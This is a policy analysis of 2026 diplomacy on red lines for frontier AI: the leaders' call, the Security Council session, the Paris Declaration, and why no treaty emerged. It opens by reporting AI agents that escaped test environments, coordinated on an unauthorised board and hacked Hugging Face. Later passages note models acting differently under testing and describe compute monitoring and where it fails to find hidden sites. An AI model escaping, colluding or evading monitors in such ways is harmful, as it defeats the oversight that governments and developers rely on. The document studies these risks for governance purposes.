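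These efforts followed an incident in July, when agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's Scientific Panel described the episode as the General Assembly opened in September. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements there. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

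### What the leaders asked for

A few days before the launch, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products.

The leaders made three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

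1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

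The leaders addressed the first request to companies, although only a law can make testing mandatory. Most of the leaders head governments that could propose such a law, but they did not promise to do so. The third request is the most ambitious but the most tentative. UN members would only "explore" the institution, and an institution that "enables" verification might leave the inspections to others.

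The leaders came closest to a prohibition when they wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not say how to tell when a system has escaped human control, and neither do China or Andy Burnham, who use nearly the same words.

### Who signed the call

According to the launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed the call, among them Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. Nine of the 20 had also joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement in 2024, so for them the third request revived an idea that governments had dropped after Seoul.

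The United States and China did not sign. On 22 September Stanciuc also listed France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India as non-signatories. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* said France's absence stood out especially because so many of its European partners had signed, but cautioned that declining to sign did not mean opposing the principle.

France, the UK and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later. The declaration says that the leaders' call, among other efforts, "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". A government could agree with that statement without wanting a new international institution. Three days after the Paris meeting, the UK and Norway promised to work together more closely on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

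Norwegian critics thought the call had little force. In Eriksen (2026), *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, the AI researcher Morten Goodwin said it had "no real power" because Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops. He also wanted Europe to put more effort into innovation. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, pointed out that the call creates no obligations and provides no sanctions, and described it as a promise to make rules. Støre acknowledged that international control could not succeed without the United States and China.

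### Is "convening" at a threshold a red line?

The leaders' proposal would set a threshold rather than a red line, because crossing it would require states to meet but would not forbid anything. A developer could train a model past the threshold and keep using it while governments arranged the meeting. In one way, this is weaker than the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, under which a company must stop if it cannot keep the risk below the limit it has set itself.

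A fact box in Eriksen's article, credited to NTB, gave Norwegian readers a stricter version, in which an institution could summon "states that cross the limits that have been set". Those limits would apply to states, and a government that crossed one would have to answer for it, which would be much closer to a red line. The thresholds in the English text concern capabilities, and crossing one would not necessarily break any rule.

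An AI institution could face the kind of disagreement that the World Health Organization faced over COVID-19, and a model's capabilities might be harder to establish than the spread of a virus. When a disease outbreak may be an international emergency, the WHO's director-general convenes a committee of experts and can then issue recommendations, which do not bind governments. The committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree that the outbreak was an emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January.

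The institution would also need to know when a model had crossed a threshold. Companies usually find out first, often during internal testing. The leaders asked for independent evaluation before deployment, which might miss a model that a company trains but uses only internally.

Still, convening governments could lead to a red line. The institution could call a meeting only if somebody had already defined the thresholds, which ministers at Seoul planned to do but never finished. Governments could also agree in advance that developers must suspend work on a model until states decide what to do, which would make the threshold a temporary prohibition. The leaders did not propose this, but it would be a fairly small addition to their text.

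### What the Security Council heard

France called the 23 September meeting while it was president of the Council. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. This would make AI a matter of international security and so part of the Council's business. Four outside speakers addressed the members.

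Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He asked for, among other things, a common way to define and report AI incidents and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Depending on its terms, a licensing system could let a government block a model before anyone used it. Neither the leaders' call nor the Paris Declaration includes that power.

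Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. This is a conditional ban, and a demanding one if someone outside the company judges the evidence. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

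Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three areas of cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to assess what frontier models can do and to verify one another's commitments
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that affect global security

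His ban would be a red line, but it would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already bars its parties from developing biological weapons by any means, and in 2004 the Security Council required all states to prohibit non-state groups from doing so. The ban concerns a use of AI, so a company could still build a model capable of helping someone make these weapons. The Beijing scientists' red line went further by covering the AI systems themselves.

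The ban could still be useful. Governments would have little reason to reject it, and if they also followed Amodei's second proposal, they could practise verifying a limit on AI before trying to agree on more controversial ones. Donald Trump had already suggested using AI to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, so the United States may find this red line the easiest to accept.

Clément Delangue spoke for Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. He wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others could learn from such incidents. But he was less worried about powerful AI than about its uneven distribution, which he called "asymmetry". Attackers and defenders may not have equally strong systems, and a few companies and countries may have far better ones than everyone else. He recommended wider use of open-source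 tools and criticised fear-based accounts of AI. Relying on open-source tools fits poorly with strict limits on capabilities, since developers cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them.

### How the governments answered

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Applied literally, this would limit the pace of development. But he asked states only to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua.

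Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, was the most receptive to the executives' warnings. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he promised to make control of AI central to the British G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls. He also wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. Under those conditions, a single state could block an agreement, and companies could not sign one alongside governments as they later did in Paris.

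The United States again rejected global governance of AI. Like Russia, it did not want an international body to decide how it controls AI. France and the UK wanted common rules, while China emphasised human control and access to the technology. Security Council decisions can bind every UN member, but any of these five permanent members can veto them. With the five divided, Amodei's narrow ban is more workable than the leaders' proposed institution because governments could adopt it without creating a new body.

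### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, and many of the roughly 50 participants joined by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published its version as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration is a different text from the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025.

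The signatories name the Seoul commitments among the efforts they are building on, but not the summits in Paris and New Delhi. They return to dangers that those two summits had largely set aside, including loss of control of AI and its misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. However, they do not use the word "threshold" or set any limit on a model's capabilities.

The first commitment is to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Policymakers, researchers and developers would support it with shared technical standards and testing methods. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository. This would make companies' claims easier to compare, but common tests do not establish which results are unacceptable.

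In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. How much this requires depends on each country's law. In the EU, the AI Act sets some requirements. The UK has no law on frontier models, so there may be no standard to comply with yet.

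Policymakers also recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but they did not commit to a particular liability rule.

Frontier developers make separate promises that vary in strength. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep its current arrangements and still comply. They merely "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, and add that addressing it should preserve the benefits of openness.

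The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. Signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, between governments and with companies. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They make a firmer promise to whistleblowers. Policymakers commit to providing secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation.

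### The shutdown promise

Developers' firmest promise is to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". It applies during training and internal use as well as after release. The coverage before release matters because the July agents escaped from a test environment, and laws such as California's SB 53 regulate internal use mainly through reporting requirements.

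The promise matches one example on the Global Call's list, a ban on systems that nobody can switch off. A developer that kept the promise strictly would never run a model it could not stop. But the developers have not said when they would use the mechanism, so a company could build a working switch and still leave a dangerous model running. Their examples also include "restrictions" and "pauses", which may fall short of a full shutdown.

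The phrase "within their control" leaves a larger gap. A developer cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, a copy that thieves have stolen, or a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers. A shutdown mechanism therefore works best before a model escapes in the way the Beijing scientists wanted to prevent.

### Who signed in Paris

The list the Dutch government published on 10 November names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

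The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives an earlier list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies. That list includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, but not Japan, Sierra Leone or the UK. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch versions add "verification". The declaration remained open to new signatories.

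The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amazon, xAI and the leading Chinese developers are also missing from the Dutch list. Google, Meta and xAI had signed Trump's accord in September, so they were willing to make some promises about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents.

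Government support was also narrower than for the leaders' call. Only five of the 20 countries on the call's launch list signed in Paris. Germany, Spain, Singapore and the European Commission did not.

Macron presented the meeting as a success, writing that "everyone" had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and developers' responsibility, but some participants did not sign the declaration. Bengio's organisation LawZero and three other civil-society groups endorsed it. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that manage the Global Call, thought it was too weak. The two reactions are compatible, because a group that wants binding limits can welcome better testing as preparation for them.

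### The two texts and the Global Call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for "clear and verifiable red lines" and for every advanced AI provider to be "accountable to shared thresholds". The table uses the four tests to compare these demands with the two texts.

| Test | Global Call | Leaders' call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it prohibit anything? | Asks governments to agree on prohibitions, but does not list them | No | No |
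| Who sets the limit? | Governments, in an international agreement | Possibly a new international institution, which would set standards | National authorities set or recognise safety standards |
| Who checks? | An independent body, under a later treaty | Independent evaluators; the institution would "enable verification" | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| What follows a breach? | "Robust enforcement mechanisms", not yet specified | States would meet if AI crossed a threshold | No penalty specified |

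The leaders' call is closer to the Global Call than the Paris Declaration is, because it proposes a combination of thresholds, verification and an international body. The Declaration has more immediate practical content and includes promises from companies that would have to carry them out.

Both also fall short of the more modest steps that the Global Call's organisers suggested for 2026. One was a ministerial statement launching treaty negotiations among willing states. The leaders' call has enough high-level support to serve as such a statement, but its signatories only asked UN members to explore an institution and did not propose a treaty or a date for talks. In Paris, governments and companies agreed to cooperate on evaluation but did not open negotiations on prohibitions.

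## Why no binding agreement had emerged by December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no government at the AI summits, in the UN talks on civilian AI or in the US–China dialogue proposed treaty text that would ban a frontier AI capability. Negotiations on red lines had not started, so an explanation for the lack of an agreement has to cover why governments did not try to reach one, as well as why they might have failed.

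Existing legal texts either cover a single jurisdiction, like the EU's AI Act, or contain no prohibitions, like the Council of Europe's convention. The red line on nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 is not legally binding.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that competition between the two countries has stalled talks on global AI governance. Each government fears that holding back would give the other a lasting advantage. If this fear is the main obstacle, the two can be expected to accept limits that preserve the balance between them and refuse those that might shift it.

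The United States and China have mostly been more willing to accept measures that require few concessions. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches required none from either side, and an incident channel requires few. Neither country has accepted a cap on what its developers may build. China also stayed out of the Seoul plan for shared thresholds when the United States supported it.

The fear of being overtaken during a pause may be exaggerated, at least if the pause is short. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a leading country that stops while its rival continues. The rival starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because about four fifths of its progress had come from the leader's ideas. The figures are illustrative, since Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would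 give a leader some time to wait for its rival to join.

Rivals can also cooperate without trusting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear arms. Scholars from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the talks' survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. But it is much easier for them to agree on the dangers than to accept limits.

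Rivalry does less to explain why other countries had not reached a binding agreement. The 29 countries that joined the leaders' call could have drafted their own treaty, and few of them are competing to build the most capable model.

### American opposition in principle

The Trump administration says it rejects global governance of AI, an objection separate from the fear of losing to China. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest one reason is that the United States can regulate its large AI industry at home if it chooses, so it has no incentive to accept constraints through an international agreement.

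In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. Rivalry is a poor explanation for that vote, because an advisory panel cannot slow down any American company. The vote fits an objection of principle, which should lead American officials to resist even bodies that have no effect on the race.

Governments were already avoiding firm limits when Trump took office in January 2025 and changed American policy, so the evidence that this change weakened international texts is mixed. The summit declarations of 2025 and 2026 no longer mentioned thresholds, but Biden was president for eight of the nearly nine months that ministers had to prepare their proposals. Negotiators had also removed a planned group of AI safety officials from the Global Digital Compact before the American election.

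Other countries could adopt a treaty without the United States, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty. That treaty still benefits its members, because a country that clears its own mines is safer. A frontier AI treaty without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers, whose models could still harm the treaty's members. American refusal makes such a treaty less valuable, which probably discouraged some governments from proposing one. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion in which participants agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum.

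### Verification

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates two questions: whether anyone could verify an agreement, and whether states would accept the monitoring it would require.

Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, most of them from 2025, and sorted the work into three tasks:

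- **Watching declared data centres.** Inspectors confirm that known chips are not doing forbidden training.
- **Tracking new chips.** Every new AI chip goes from the factory to a monitored site.
- **Finding hidden sites.** Someone locates the chips that their owners never declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could monitor declared data centres with existing methods. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, who could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

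Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

Hidden data centres are much harder to monitor. Researchers usually measure a site's computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner was trying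 to hide it.

Sales records help limit how many AI chips could go untraced. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the compute limit. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. They would take about three days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, a size several hundred times smaller than the sites satellites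 can reliably find.

The limit would also have to fall over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, his colleague Scher (2026) lists 28 measures for enforcing such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated reviews of companies' code. Some are not ready to use. Scher also reports that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably detect experiments that small. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the larger experiments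 that show whether an idea works at scale. They could also keep track of researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier.

Testing the models can support these checks but not replace them. Inspectors could test a company's models at intervals and investigate any improvement that permitted work does not explain. But Barnett points out that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Tests also cannot prove that a developer has deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so a developer could easily keep a copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from training such a model.

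It is uncertain whether states would accept all this. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot currently accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments accepted costly nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors, is a less encouraging precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will be harder still to verify, because software is intangible and has both civilian and military uses.

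Verification has not been the main obstacle so far, because governments never reached the stage of proposing limits and disagreeing about inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that states sometimes sign a ban they cannot verify, although the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Some governments may have kept quiet because they expected verification to fail, but there is little direct evidence of this. The lawyers Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could check constraints on frontier development.

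### Definitions and evidence

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of the risks. Companies control most technical evaluations of their own models, so few governments can check the evidence for themselves. Barnett adds that weak benchmarks make it hard to infer the level of risk from a test result, and therefore to set a clear red line.

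Disagreements over terms can slow negotiations, as they have in the talks on autonomous weapons, and governments have not yet defined even "incident" or "human control" for frontier AI.

Treaties can work with general definitions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes instead of listing forbidden germs, and leaves states to apply that standard as science changes. In November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons although they still disagreed about definitions. Scientists and diplomats usually settle such details during negotiations, so the lack of definitions for frontier AI is probably more a result of the lack of negotiations than a cause of it.

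The lack of evidence of danger is a more serious gap because it affects whether governments see any reason to negotiate. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw growing agreement among major reports about the risks, but they disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before artificial general intelligence (AGI) had visibly arrived.

### Company policies and national laws

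Safety frameworks and national laws may also have made a treaty seem less urgent. This explanation is mostly an inference from events since Seoul, as it has no leading advocate. Donald Trump and the British minister Kanishka Narayan have come closest to endorsing it. Trump praised the industry's "self-policing", and Narayan claimed that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence.

Demand for an agreement did not fall as these substitutes spread, which suggests they did not work. Campaigners launched the Global Call in September 2025, when many companies already had frameworks and California was a week away from enacting its law. The European Commission, which enforces the strictest law, joined the leaders' call a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked governments for common rules.

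The argument is more convincing for the period just after Seoul. Companies were producing thresholds, so ministers could let their own work lapse without leaving an obvious gap.

### Scattered forums and consensus rules

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that AI governance would inevitably be fragmented, because the United States favours markets, the EU emphasises rights and China gives the state the leading role. Events in the summer of 2026 supported this prediction. Within weeks of the UN's first Global Dialogue and the launch of China's AI organisation in Shanghai, the United States held a summit of Pax Silica, its technology supply chain initiative, and issued a statement favouring AI growth with 34 other countries. According to Brookings, governments consulted before the UN Dialogue ranked help with building AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first.

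Wilkinson and colleagues warn that consensus rules weaken texts until every party can accept them. The 2025 UN talks on the Dialogue fit that description. The General Assembly's resolutions on weapons, which passed by majority vote, contained firmer demands.

However, a veto cannot explain why the leaders' call was cautious. Its signatories chose to join and nobody could block them, yet they did not propose a prohibition. Consensus does not always prevent bans. In 1995 the parties to the convention that now hosts the autonomous weapons talks agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people. Bruun and colleagues note that states could also leave a blocked forum to negotiate on autonomous weapons, as they did when they concluded the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN.

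### Too little time

The Global Call allowed just over 15 months, from 22 September 2025 to the end of 2026. That is a very short time to negotiate a treaty with thresholds, inspectors and penalties. The talks on autonomous weapons took 13 years to reach the drafting stage.

Governments have agreed to simpler bans more quickly. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to return to Ottawa to sign a ban on landmines, and they did so fourteen months later. Norway launched talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, and governments adopted a treaty fifteen months later. A committed group of states backed both efforts, and campaigners had already spent years collecting evidence of the harm these weapons caused.

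Lack of time was not the main problem, since governments did not have even an unfinished draft by December 2026. The Global Call's organisers had also suggested that governments might only begin negotiations by the deadline, and beginning them would not have taken fifteen months.

### Does rapid progress need a crisis?

In March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Wilkinson and colleagues argued in a Chatham House report that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great for governments and companies to ignore. A crisis focuses attention, makes agreements harder to block and makes cooperation look necessary. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, for example, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond.

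The researchers do not think that any disaster will do. They identify four conditions that help a crisis to produce lasting rules:

1. People understand the event as an international crisis, and not as an isolated failure.
2. Someone with recognised authority can act quickly.
3. Institutions already exist through which governments can turn decisions into action.
4. The main players have compatible incentives, so that the reforms last.

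The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions fairly well, because it hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and the G20 already existed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 met fewer of them. The malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. The UK reformed its response to cyberattacks, but little new international governance followed, because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan.

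The autumn of 2026 looks more like the aftermath of WannaCry. AI dominated speeches at the General Assembly within three months of the hack, and governments and companies produced the leaders' call, the White House accord and the Paris Declaration. The incidents clearly increased attention and brought loss of control back into official texts, but they did not produce a binding agreement. This fits the four conditions, since the hack caused no known injuries, did not threaten the major economies and fell under no international body's authority.

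Some of that autumn's diplomacy had earlier origins. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Trump and Xi had agreed in May to launch a dialogue between their governments. The experts on autonomous weapons already had a mandate that was due to end in 2026. The autumn's events therefore support a modest version of the argument, that incidents speed up diplomacy already under way.

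The stronger claim is difficult to test because its defenders can say that any incident that didn't lead to a treaty was too small. Governments have also banned weapons without waiting for a disaster, as when they agreed to prohibit blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. And an AI crisis could push governments further apart if the victim mistook an accident for an attack.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaty frameworks now, with red lines agreed in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. This advice is sensible but in some tension with their diagnosis. Experts can draft a treaty at any time, but if governments could agree on its red lines in advance, they would hardly need a crisis to adopt it.

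### How the explanations interact

Gan's model shows how political willingness and verification fit together. In simplified form, a pause between two countries can hold if

*C*(*W*) ≤ min(*G*₁, *G*₂)

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are what the two countries gain by cooperating. *W* is how long one country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed development, and *C* is the cost of enough monitoring to deter either from doing so. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need.

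Better inspection technology makes no difference if one government sees no benefit in any limit, which is roughly the situation with American opposition today. Once both governments want a limit, the cost of monitoring can determine whether they agree on one.

In Gan's example, each country keeps adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier. The lagging country would need twelve months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. The pause stops being sustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make any pause unsustainable. These results depend on assumed values for what each country gains, and Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. They still suggest that governments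 planning a pause of several years would need much cheaper monitoring or additional terms. For instance, the pause in the example lasts about 25 months if both sides commit to verified safety research.

Refusing a limit now can also make it harder to verify one later. Barnett considers a state's rejection of inspections reversible, since a new leader can change the policy, but he considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. If Washington and Beijing wait several years before accepting a limit, they may have to look for much smaller sites, because better algorithms need less computing power.

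Clearer evidence of danger would raise what both governments expect to gain from cooperation, making them more willing to accept the burdens of inspections. In forums that decide by consensus, a single government can block an agreement.

### Obstacles to any treaty and to a broad one

MIRI's draft is an example of a broad treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would ban the development of superintelligence and could respond to projects elsewhere with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold. Nearly every obstacle discussed above applies to MIRI's draft, and most apply to the milder proposal.

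Some international lawyers prefer to start with narrower agreements. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends separate agreements on specific problems, beginning with armed conflict and autonomous weapons in particular. Focusing on one problem leaves governments less to bargain over and lets them use methods that have worked before. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that existing international law already applies to AI and that governments should not overlook it while discussing new treaties. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, see an urgent need for international legal efforts after the industry's own warnings.

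Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons needs no new institution, and governments could adopt it without measuring a model's capabilities or finding hidden data centres. Neither the United States nor China would lose an advantage it publicly says it wants. Difficult verification, missing definitions and rivalry would therefore be much smaller obstacles to this ban than to a broad treaty, although a ban without inspections would also be easier to break.

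Some basic obstacles could block any treaty. A major power might refuse every new legal obligation, or one member of a consensus forum might veto even a modest text. A treaty also needs a government to propose it and recruit others, and none has come forward to do so for frontier AI. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that many countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about access to it than about strict rules, which may explain the lack of a sponsor.

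Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries avoid formal bargaining for now and instead pursue a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and open-source policy. Such an exchange would face few obstacles but would produce no red lines.

### The explanations against the cases

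The table shows how well each explanation fits the weakness of the texts that governments produced.

| Explanation | Summits, 2024–26 | UN resolutions on civilian AI | US–China dialogue | Leaders' call and Paris Declaration | Would it block a narrow ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China rivalry | Partly: China avoided the Seoul thresholds | Partly: China feared technology controls | Well | Partly: neither power signed | Only if the ban shifted the balance |
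| US opposition in principle | Partly: only from 2025 | Poorly: the texts came before the open rejection | Partly: Washington talks but accepts no limits | Partly: it makes a treaty among the others less useful | Probably not, if no new body is involved |
| Verification | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | No |
| Definitions and evidence | Partly: nobody defined the thresholds | Poorly: no prohibition to define | Partly: "incident" remains undefined | Partly: "human control" remains undefined | Seldom |
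| Company policies and national laws | Partly: companies set thresholds instead | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly: signatories wanted more | No |
| Forums and consensus rules | Partly | Well | Poorly: only two parties | Poorly: no state had a veto | Yes, within a consensus forum |
| Too little time | Poorly: Seoul and Paris came before the Global Call | Poorly: all came before it | Poorly | Poorly: no treaty talks had begun | No |

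The best-supported explanations are US-Chinese rivalry and American opposition. The rivalry explains what each country would accept from the other, while American opposition explains the hostility since 2025 to international bodies, including harmless ones. Consensus rules explain much of why the UN texts are weak, but little outside the UN. Lack of time is the least-supported explanation.

Verification could be the hardest problem for a broad treaty, but governments will not find out until the United States and China both want one. The least explained part of the record is why the governments that say they want limits have been so cautious. They could have proposed a narrow ban without solving any of the harder problems, but none had done so by early December.
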